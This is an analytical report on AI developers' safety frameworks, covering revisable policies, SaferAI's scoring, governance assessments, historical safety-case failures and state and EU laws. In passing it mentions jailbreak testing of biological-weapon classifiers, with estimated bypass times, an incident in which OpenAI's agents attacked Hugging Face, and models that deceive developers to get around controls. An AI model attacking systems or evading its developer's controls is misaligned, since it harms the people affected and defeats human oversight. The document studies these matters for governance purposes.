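2. Rigorous methods for measuring and controlling that risk may take much longer.
3. Companies will not stop developing models in the meantime, so waiting for rigour means going without protection.
4. A rough plan gives some protection now, and using it teaches people how to write a better one.
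5. **When companies revise their plans, the revisions tend towards better protection.**
6. Developers should therefore publish rough plans early and remain free to revise them.

The argument depends most on step 5, because someone could accept the first four steps and still want a plan that a company can tighten whenever it likes but loosen only with an outsider's permission. Letting companies loosen their own plans is worthwhile only if they mostly use that freedom to drop rules that don't work, rather than rules that cost too much.

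Karnofsky argues that a bad rule can itself reduce safety. It takes safety staff away from more useful work, it encourages people to satisfy the wording and ignore the purpose, and it can turn colleagues against safety measures in general. He wants "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain". He worries, for example, that Anthropic's effort to stop anyone from stealing its model weights led the company to neglect duller security work that would have protected it against many kinds of attack.

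Anthropic seems to have changed its approach. Mathur reports that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems by November 2026. This is consistent with step 5, though new AI tools for finding such flaws may explain more of this work than the policy does.

### How a written plan could change what a company does

The first way is by getting people to do work they would otherwise put off. Anthropic's early policy required it to make its models hard to "jailbreak" (trick into giving help they should refuse) for requests about chemical and biological weapons. Researchers built classifiers, separate programs that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Different departments, which had other priorities, also had to fit the classifiers into the company's products, keep them cheap, handle complaints from customers whose harmless questions they blocked,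 and make sure that partners selling the model ran them too. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have coordinated all this without something very like the policy.

This is the defenders' best example, but even he isn't sure the result was worth all the effort. Commenters on his post disagreed about how strong the protection is. One guessed that it would take about ten hours to bypass it. Another, whose team had tested the filters, said that their successful method for biological questions took closer to 40 hours, and that the vulnerability has since been fixed.

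A plan does less to secure a budget. Anthropic requires its Responsible Scaling Officer to ensure that the policy has enough resources, but it doesn't state an amount. Williams and Freund suggest that the company could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its roadmap goals. This would have cost relatively little and left the company free to change its methods.

Staff can also use a written plan to challenge their own leaders. An engineer who thinks a safeguard is too weak has a better argument if the company has publicly promised a stronger one. At Anthropic, employees can report a possible breach anonymously, and at least one executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer can receive the reports. The board gets a quarterly update on these reports. At least 200 employees see the full risk reports, so they can notice when the public version leaves out something important.

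After Anthropic published a report on its safeguards in 2025, colleagues often told people who wanted to relax one, "If we change this, we'll have to explain why". Karnofsky likes this because it discourages changes that add risk without forbidding them.

### How practice spreads to rivals and regulators

Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some companies have since added classifiers like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons.

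It is hard to tell how much of this was copying. Several companies might have written frameworks even if Anthropic had not gone first, because Karnofsky and METR were promoting the idea to the industry in 2023 and governments obtained the pledges at Seoul the following year. The classifiers are stronger evidence of copying, because no company had to adopt that safeguard to honour its pledge.

Karnofsky once expected companies to compete over the wording of their policies, but he now expects a few companies with committed staff to do good work and others to match the parts the public can see. Anthropic's policy doesn't force rivals to write thorough risk reports, but a thin report will look bad next to a good one. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that clearly works better and costs about the same.

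The Frontier Model Forum makes a related case for shared practice. Developers, academics and independent researchers each study part of a threat, so no company has to work out alone how someone might misuse a model. The Forum's members have already come to focus on similar dangers, and they can add others when the evidence changes because their frameworks are easy to amend.

The Forum acknowledges that this approach can lead to "risk creep", because some developers judge a new model by the risk it adds to what is already available. As a hypothetical example, if each new release were 10% riskier than the riskiest model on the market, ten releases would raise the accepted risk to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1^10), although no company took a large step. A fixed limit would prevent this, but a company that kept to one might fall behind rivals that didn't. The Forum thinks common methods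 could help and regards the question as open.

In Karnofsky's account, regulators come last because a government finds it much harder than a company to publish a rough rule and fix it later. Each change to a law means another political fight. He therefore suggested laws that require companies to have risk management practices, perhaps with outside audits, but leave the details to the companies. California, New York and the European Union have done something similar. They now expect frontier developers to write and publish frameworks, which Anthropic counts among its policy's successes. But Karnofsky says no law has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. He expects lawmakers to require mainly what developers already do, which makes the content of the voluntary plans matter more.

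### Whether a company can be held to a plan it can rewrite

One commenter on Karnofsky's post compared Anthropic's policy to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages. A week later, the site uses a clause that lets it change the promise, and sends the messages to strangers. "That's not how commitments work," he wrote. He says Anthropic employees repeatedly told him the policy was binding. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression, though the policy had always allowed for revision.

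Defenders reply that a company can't quietly weaken its plan. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed. It also says it will try not to lower a roadmap goal "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. Revision is also slow. Karnofsky began pushing for the February 2026 rewrite a year earlier.

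Small changes are easy to follow. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months and explained that rushing made the tests worse. According to the July 2026 change log, the full risk reports now go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, because some of the contents are too sensitive to share so widely. Readers may find either reason unconvincing, but they can dispute it because it was stated.

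The system worked least well for the largest change. Anthropic's update page has marked-up comparisons for several minor versions but not for the February rewrite, perhaps because too much changed for one to be readable. Williams and Freund compared the old and new policies and found that the new one dropped radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations, and gave no reason. Outsiders could therefore see the retreat, but they had to compare the texts themselves and could only guess at the reason.

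Visibility also doesn't stop a company that is willing to take the criticism. Williams and Freund defend the rewrite on narrower grounds: they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think an honest statement of what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep. This is a good reason to prefer the new policy to the old one, but by assuming that the old promise would not have held, they concede much of the objection.

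Defenders can also point to what Anthropic does without being required to. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, critics list the 2026 policy among the company's retreats, and chief executive Dario Amodei has responded by listing costly decisions, including the delayed release of Mythos. In November 2026 Anthropic put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company can evidently slow down without having promised to. But this is better evidence about Anthropic's current leaders than about revisable plans, and Amodei himself is calling for legislation.

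### What would count against this view

The claim that revisions tend towards better protection can be tested. It would be weakened if companies mostly loosened their rules just before those rules became burdensome, or if they kept revising their documents without resolving the same open questions. It would also be weakened if other developers followed Anthropic in dropping promises but not in publishing roadmaps and risk reports, which is one of Williams and Freund's concerns.

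Anthropic's roadmap is an early test of this kind of plan, and the results so far are good. By April 2026 the company had met two goals, including one to launch ambitious security research projects. That goal was fairly easy to meet, since launching a project doesn't in itself improve security, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

A harder goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in Anthropic's reward programme. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with several months of outside results. Anthropic had said in advance that it was only moderately confident of success, so the goal does not look like a formality. But the company chose the goal, ran the comparison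 and graded the result itself. The first important goal it misses will be more informative, especially if meeting it late would delay a product.

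## The case that the process yields mainly documents

When Anthropic grades its own roadmap goals, outsiders have to take much of the result on trust. Critics of the whole process accept that developers write frameworks, reports and lists of risks, but doubt that these documents restrain anyone. The most detailed evidence for this view is SaferAI's study of the twelve published frameworks.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

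Stelling and colleagues scored each company's framework against 65 criteria, for a total of 780 scores. With each score they published the passages behind it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, which together run to more than 100,000 words. One researcher scored how the companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and another scored their governance, meaning who decides, who advises and who checks. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

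On each criterion, a framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. The higher scores are 75%, 90% and 100%. A company that writes "we will" scores higher than one that writes "we may consider".

One criterion is whether the company has defined its risk tolerance for every type of risk it covers. A written description of an unacceptable scenario is enough. Meta received 75% because it lists outcomes it must try to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI received 50% because it gives figures for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but sets no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind received 10% because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase.

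The score then passes through several layers of weighting:

1. The criterion is one of three equally weighted criteria on defining a tolerance. The other two ask for probabilities, and Meta received 10% and 0% on them, so its average is 28%.
2. That average makes up 80% of the score for setting a tolerance. The other 20% is for how the company chose it, where Meta received nothing. This brings the score down to 22%.
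3. Setting a tolerance makes up 35% of the score for risk analysis and evaluation. Meta received 29% on the remaining 65%, which brings it to 27%.
4. Risk analysis and evaluation is a quarter of the overall score.

This criterion therefore accounts for about 2.3% of the total (1/3 × 0.8 × 0.35 × 0.25). Small gaps in the ranking mean very little, because if Meta had received Google DeepMind's 10% on this criterion, Meta's overall score would have fallen by about 1.5 points, probably enough to put it behind Google DeepMind instead of just ahead.

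| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
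| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best peer practice combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

For the last row, Stelling and colleagues combined the highest scores any company achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted every peer's best practice would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, perhaps because banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors that AI developers could copy. In risk analysis, even the combined best practice reaches only 39%, possibly because the methods don't exist yet.

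The 54% is slightly too high as a measure of what a leading developer could promise. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. A firm whose models are far from dangerous can promise to halt development at a high threshold without expecting to have to stop.

### What the wording leaves open

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are currently more useful to companies developing their own risk management than to outsiders trying to hold those companies to account. A sentence such as "we may add further safeguards" can be useful to a team that is still learning, but an outsider can't use it to show that the company broke a promise, because it is consistent with both adding safeguards and not adding them.

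The companies often use their loosest wording for the most expensive actions. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk is "material and unjustifiable", which leaves it free to keep the system running or to decide that the risk is justifiable. Google DeepMind lists safeguards against misuse that it "may" apply once a model reaches a critical level. G42 seeks outside advice on its assessments "as deemed appropriate".

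Meta's threshold applies if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so it depends on what other companies have released. If two companies had models that could each enable the same fraud, neither model would uniquely enable it. A literal reader could then conclude that Meta's threshold no longer applied, even though the public would be in more danger than before.

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but they are much less clear about what would force them to stop. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeeding. All twelve scored 0% for promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.

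Some of the vagueness is probably honest. Amazon spends almost three pages on how it would protect a model from theft, down to the encryption standards, and received 74% for these measures. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%. Computer security has long-established methods, but there are no comparable ones for keeping control of a model that resists oversight. A company that admitted it was still researching this problem would be more credible than one that wrote three confident pages about it.

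### What the scores can't measure

A company may score low because it does little or because it writes little down, and good writing alone may explain a high score. The study also checks whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could score well by setting a clear threshold that is far too high, or by promising an audit and then hiring an incompetent auditor.

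The benchmark comes from a risk management framework that SaferAI's own staff had proposed, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other industries. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company does 18% of what is necessary. Someone who thinks AI needs a different approach from nuclear power can reject the benchmark and most of the scores with it. G42, which had SaferAI's help in writing its framework, came third. This may reflect good advice as much as favouritism, and readers can check the published reasoning to judge.

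The scores also mostly predate the revisions of 2026, including Anthropic's rewrite in February, Google DeepMind's new version in April and OpenAI's framework for regulators in May. Some gaps may have closed since then, but others may have opened, because Anthropic has withdrawn the promise to pause for which it received 50%.

### Two broader assessments

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, assesses what companies do as well as what they write. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators, from test results to whistleblowing policies. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received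 a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The institute concluded that developers were publishing fuller frameworks but with "weak teeth". Some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The institute recommended that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and that Google DeepMind make clear who can halt a release without the executives' agreement.

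The grades give little support to the claim that companies write much better than they act. One of the six areas covers the frameworks, and another covers the risk assessments that companies have carried out. Anthropic received a B- for its framework and a C+ for its assessments, OpenAI a C+ for both, Google DeepMind a C and a C+, and Meta a C- and a D+. If the frameworks were mostly for show, their grades should be well above those for the assessments. This is only weak evidence, because the experts answered different questions in each area and relied heavily on what companies disclosed. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so a C+ could mean that all seven experts agreed or that they disagreed widely.

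*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation, assesses 24 countries instead of companies. It is relevant here because company documents restrain companies more if a government can check them. Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country from public sources, as of 31 August 2026. They used the answers to rate 22 indicators from S, the highest tier, down to D, and counted S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". They gave no country an overall score.

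Governments were better at setting rules than at checking whether anyone follows them. Sixteen of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for writing and updating standards, ten for disclosure by AI companies, six for reporting incidents and five for controlling how systems are deployed. The researchers warn that they may have missed arrangements that countries haven't made public.

Even the figure of ten may overstate how well countries are doing. A country can earn an A for disclosure if its law requires companies to disclose information, a company publishes a transparency report and a regulator issues guidance, even if nobody has checked whether the report is true. To earn an A for incident reporting, a country needs a public record of an authority receiving or handling an actual incident. This stricter test may explain part of the difference between ten and six.

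The three assessments are not independent. The Future of Life Institute's four indicators for safety frameworks have the same names as SaferAI's four groups of criteria. Two of SaferAI's authors contributed to the World Internet Conference's report, and Zeng Yi, who co-led that report, was one of the institute's seven experts. Their shared finding that checking is weak therefore counts for less than three independent findings would.

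### Why organisations write plans that don't work

These assessments don't explain why a company would put so much effort into documents that change little. Researchers who studied oil companies, employers and the armed forces had offered several explanations long before frontier AI existed.

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke described plans he called "fantasy documents". An organisation sometimes has to convince the public that it can control a danger it has almost no experience of, so it writes a detailed plan, often by treating the danger as a larger version of a familiar one. The plan reassures people, although nobody has good reason to think it would work.

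One of his cases is the oil spill plan for Prince William Sound in Alaska. Alyeska, the consortium that ran the oil terminal there, had planned for a spill of 200,000 barrels and expected to get its equipment to the ship in about five hours. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989 and spilled somewhat more than the planned amount, the response barge was out of service and took about 14 hours to arrive. The plan would have failed even if the barge had arrived on time, because nobody had ever cleaned up a spill of that size in open water.

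AI developers are in a similar position when they plan for losing control of a model, because they have little experience of the danger and governments and customers want reassurance. But they can rehearse more than an oil company can. Alyeska couldn't practice on a real 200,000-barrel spill, whereas OpenAI can time its emergency stop and Anthropic can pay outsiders to attack its filters. Many developers also admit in their frameworks how much they don't know. This makes the frameworks vague, but it also means they don't fit Clarke's definition of a fantasy document, which has to promise control.

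Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often find it too difficult or expensive to judge the work itself, so they examine the organisation's own system for controlling it. The organisation then has a reason to build a system that is easy to audit, and the audit becomes a ritual that reassures people but gives them little knowledge of the work. Under the old British quality standard BS 5750, for example, an inspector checked whether a manufacturer had written procedures and followed them, so a firm that consistently made a mediocre product could pass.

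Anthropic's 2025 policy fits this description closely. It committed the company to an outside review about once a year, but limited that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that someone had written a report on a model without checking whether the report's conclusion was right. SaferAI's scores could have the same effect, since a typical company could triple its score by copying the best passages from its peers' frameworks. Power's argument fits Apollo Research and METR much less well, because their staff examine models and training records directly.

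Power's auditors come from outside the organisation, but Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, showed how organisations themselves can come to define what counts as obeying a law. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) and *Working Law* (2016), she examined how American employers responded to civil rights legislation, which banned discrimination but was vague about what employers had to do. Employers set up equal opportunity offices, policies and complaint procedures, some of which changed very little. Over time, judges began to treat the presence of these structures as evidence that an employer had complied.

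Edelman's clearest example is sexual harassment cases. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that an employer could in some circumstances defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use its procedures. The ruling put employers with a written policy and a complaints office in a much stronger position. Edelman objected that courts often didn't ask whether employees could safely use the office.

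Something similar could happen to safety frameworks, because California requires large developers to follow frameworks that they write themselves. If regulators come to treat a published framework as proof of safety, companies will have set the standard they are judged by. But the cases differ in important ways. The employers were responding to a law, while most AI developers wrote their frameworks before any law required them. American regulators and courts also had to deal with huge numbers of employers, whereas only about a dozen developers have frameworks, and specialists read every new version line by line.

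### When safety work leaves the work unchanged

A company can also do a lot of safety work in good faith without making anyone safer. In *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019), workplace safety researchers Andrew Rae and David Provan define "safety work" as whatever people do in the name of safety, such as writing assessments, holding meetings and giving training. They use "the safety of work" to mean whether people get hurt. Safety work also reassures managers, satisfies customers and demonstrates good faith, so an organisation may keep doing it even if it prevents no accidents.

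Rae later helped test this on a large construction project. Workers filled in a "Take 5" card, a short written risk assessment, before starting a task. The researchers compared periods when the cards were compulsory, optional and banned. They found no evidence that the cards improved planning, made workers more careful or helped managers deal with hazards. Workers often thought the cards were useful to someone other than themselves. The cards did leave a record that could protect people from blame after an accident.

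The criticism fits best where the only result of safety work is another document. A threat model that no engineer reads, for example, would be the AI equivalent of a Take 5 checklist. But a good deal of safety work at AI companies is built into the product or the computer system. A filter that blocks a request for help with a pathogen works whether or not anyone has read the report about it, and so does a barrier that keeps an agent off the internet. A simple way to find work that produces only documents is to ask which employee would have done something differently without it.

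The Nimrod Review shows how badly a safety case can fail. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably leaked and touched a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had worked with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team between 2001 and 2005 to prepare a safety case for the aircraft, which was meant to find this kind of danger.

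Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the review, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and so had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer when handing over the work. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the safety case without reading BAE's reports. The documents recorded the fire hazard but wrongly rated it improbable.

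The parallel with AI is strongest where a company treats a clean record as evidence of safety. If it has released ten models without a catastrophe, staff may write the eleventh report with the conclusion already in mind. The people who sign it may also be under pressure to release the model that week. But the Nimrod was an old aircraft that people had stopped worrying about, whereas few people at a frontier developer could honestly assume that their models were safe anyway after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

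Haddon-Cave thought that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the crash. He wanted safety cases to be short, easy to understand and written mainly by the people who operate the equipment. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. An AI developer could adopt all of these proposals without a breakthrough in AI research.

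### How defenders of the documents reply

Defenders can answer that a developer's practice may be better than its documents suggest. This may be true of Google DeepMind. It finished one point behind Meta in SaferAI's study, but the Future of Life Institute's experts, who also considered its research and testing, placed it well ahead of Meta.

Companies also have a legal reason to promise less than they actually do. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so a cautious lawyer would delete any commitment the company might one day fail to keep. This would lower the framework's score even if the safety team carried on as before.

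This is a good answer to anyone who treats a low score as proof of neglect. It is less helpful to the public, because the company can stop an unpublished practice without telling anyone. The World Internet Conference notes that outsiders can't easily tell from a company's statements whether it has fully implemented its safeguards.

The other reply is that records let people hold a company to account later. Samadi (2026) argues in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* that these documents turn a private judgement into one that others can review. OpenAI's leaders can still accept a risk that worries their advisers. But if the release goes badly, an investigator can ask for the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report, and find out what the advisers recommended and who accepted the remaining risk. Without such records, everyone could claim to have thought that someone else was responsible.

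The Nimrod case supports this reply as well as the criticism. The safety case failed to protect the crew, but Haddon-Cave used its records to trace which hazards BAE had left open and to name the people he held responsible. Managers who expect such an inquiry may also take more care before they sign a safety case.

Haddon-Cave, however, was working on behalf of a government minister and could study the internal files. A member of the public who reads a system card has only the company's summary. Samadi accepts that such a summary may give the outcome without the full reasoning. He compares the duties that the documents assign to each person, but doesn't test whether those people carried them out. Holding people accountable afterwards also helps least with the dangers that the frameworks mainly address. The Nimrod inquiry could help protect other crews, but an investigation after an engineered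 pandemic might come too late for millions of people.

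## The case that a plan binds only when a law backs it

The Nimrod inquiry had government backing, and people who want legislation on frontier AI think developers' plans need the same. They argue that a company will reliably keep an expensive promise only if someone can discover and penalise a breach, and if its competitors have the same duty.

### Why a costly promise is hard to keep alone

Anthropic used part of this argument when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. In a hypothetical example of the argument, two developers are about to release new models, and each could first spend two months on extra tests. If both test, each loses $20 million in sales but gains $50 million from the lower risk of a disaster that would damage the whole industry. If only one tests, it loses $100 million as customers leave for its rival, which gains $60 million. Each also gains $25 million, because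 the risk falls half as much as it would if both tested.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | +$30 million | −$75 million |
| **Company skips the tests** | +$85 million | $0 |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns more by skipping the tests. The rival is in the same position, so neither tests, although both would be $30 million better off if they did. An agreement between them wouldn't help, since each would profit from breaking it.

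A legal duty can change this, but only if the penalty for a breach is large enough. The expected penalty has to exceed $75 million for testing to be the better choice even when the rival cheats. If the authorities discover only one breach in four, the penalty itself has to exceed $300 million.

The example leaves out reputation, staff views and a company's own fear of the danger, any of which can lead the company to keep a promise at a loss. It also holds only if the law covers both companies. If the rival is in a country with no such law, the careful developer still loses its customers.

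### How California turns a plan into a duty

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

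A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The company chooses what to promise in the framework, but the requirement to "comply with" it lets the state penalise the company for breaking those promises.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten topics that the framework has to cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use. The company must describe its approach to each one, but the law doesn't specify where a threshold should be or how well a safeguard has to work.

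The law covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A cyberattack in which a criminal directs the model at each step seems to fall outside this definition.

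A large developer has several other duties:

- **Reports on each model.** By the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.
- **Internal use.** It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.
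- **Incidents.** It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- **Honesty.** It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, including incident reporting, but the penalty section applies only to large developers.

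SB 53 gives a framework more force than a promise on a website, though it only partly meets the four conditions for a binding commitment. It supplies a consequence for violations and helps with detection, because employees who work on critical safety risks can report violations to the Attorney General and the company cannot lawfully retaliate. But the company still decides how clear each promise is and whether it stays in place. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's own policy is stricter and requires publication by the day a change takes effect.

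The definition of an incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so it would probably have to qualify under the category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That category requires a materially increased catastrophic risk and excludes evaluations designed to provoke such behaviour, so lawyers could argue about whether it covers the attack.

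Earlier drafts were tougher. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, legislators removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. According to another analysis for the California Legislature, the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, some kinds of incident now count only if they cause harm, and assessments of internal use are no longer public. These changes fit Karnofsky's expectation that lawmakers would mainly require what developers already do.

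### The European route

Under SB 53, a company can break the law by breaking its own plan. The EU's AI Act instead places safety duties directly on the developer, which can use its plan to show that it has met them. The path from the Act to the company's documents has four steps:

1. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, points out that California's threshold is higher, by a factor of ten.
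2. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.
3. The developer can rely on the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance. A developer that doesn't sign, such as Meta, has to show that it complies by other adequate means.
4. A signatory writes a framework that covers its models in general and a report on each model that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. It gives both to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

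The Commission fines companies for breaching the Act, since the Code is not a law. But the Act requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the Code when setting a fine. A signatory that ignores the Code also loses its simplest way of proving that it complied with the Act.

The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and seek access to the source code. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, and it can restrict a model or order it off the market. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

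Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 2.5 billion, 3% is 75 million, about the amount needed in the example of the two developers. California caps the fine for one violation at $1 million, whatever the company's size. That is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

### New York and Illinois

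New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's model. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can write further rules, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This rulemaking power may matter more than the shorter deadline, because the office might be able to clarify requirements without waiting for the legislature to amend the law.

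Illinois passed the third such law in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it uses the same core template as the other two, with some additions. The most important is that large developers will need an annual audit by an independent third party from 2028. According to MS Law Group, the auditor must check whether the company follows its own framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work.

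The developer hires the auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to be lenient, as in financial auditing. But the auditor can look for breaches that California's authorities would probably hear about only from an employee or after an accident.

| | What the company must write | Who reads it | Who can test it | Maximum cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework, reports on new models, summaries of internal-use assessments | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for internal use | No required auditor; staff can report violations | $1 million per violation |
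| EU AI Act, for signatories of the Code | Framework and model reports | The AI Office | The Commission or experts it appoints | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; loss of the EU market |
| New York RAISE Act | Framework and reports, much as in California | The public and the state | No required annual auditor | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework, reports on new models and a summary of each audit | The public and the state | An independent auditor every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

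The information on the Illinois penalties comes from a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. According to the summary, only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, so private citizens cannot sue under it.

### Enforcement so far

Most experience with enforcement comes from California, because the New York and Illinois laws don't apply until 2027 and the Commission has had its powers for only a few months.

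The first public allegation of a breach came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that this was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that under OpenAI's framework this rating required extra safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them.

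OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said the model had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But OpenAI called its framework "ambiguous" on this point and acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy.

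Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text didn't seem ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release, and noted that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That earlier result doesn't prove that the model's successor had crossed OpenAI's threshold, but it makes the company's confidence harder to accept without seeing the tests.

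The Attorney General's office declined to say whether it was investigating. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, safety experts again questioned whether OpenAI had complied with the same safeguard, according to Fortune (2026). California sued OpenAI over that attack in November, but the title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead of SB 53.

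No court seems to have decided yet what it means to "comply with" a framework, but the dispute is still some evidence for the law's supporters. A year earlier, OpenAI would have faced only criticism. In 2026 it had to take a position on what a sentence in its own framework required, with a possible penalty if it was wrong. California is also building up its expertise through an AI oversight programme in the Attorney General's office, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

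### How the law can reward vague promises

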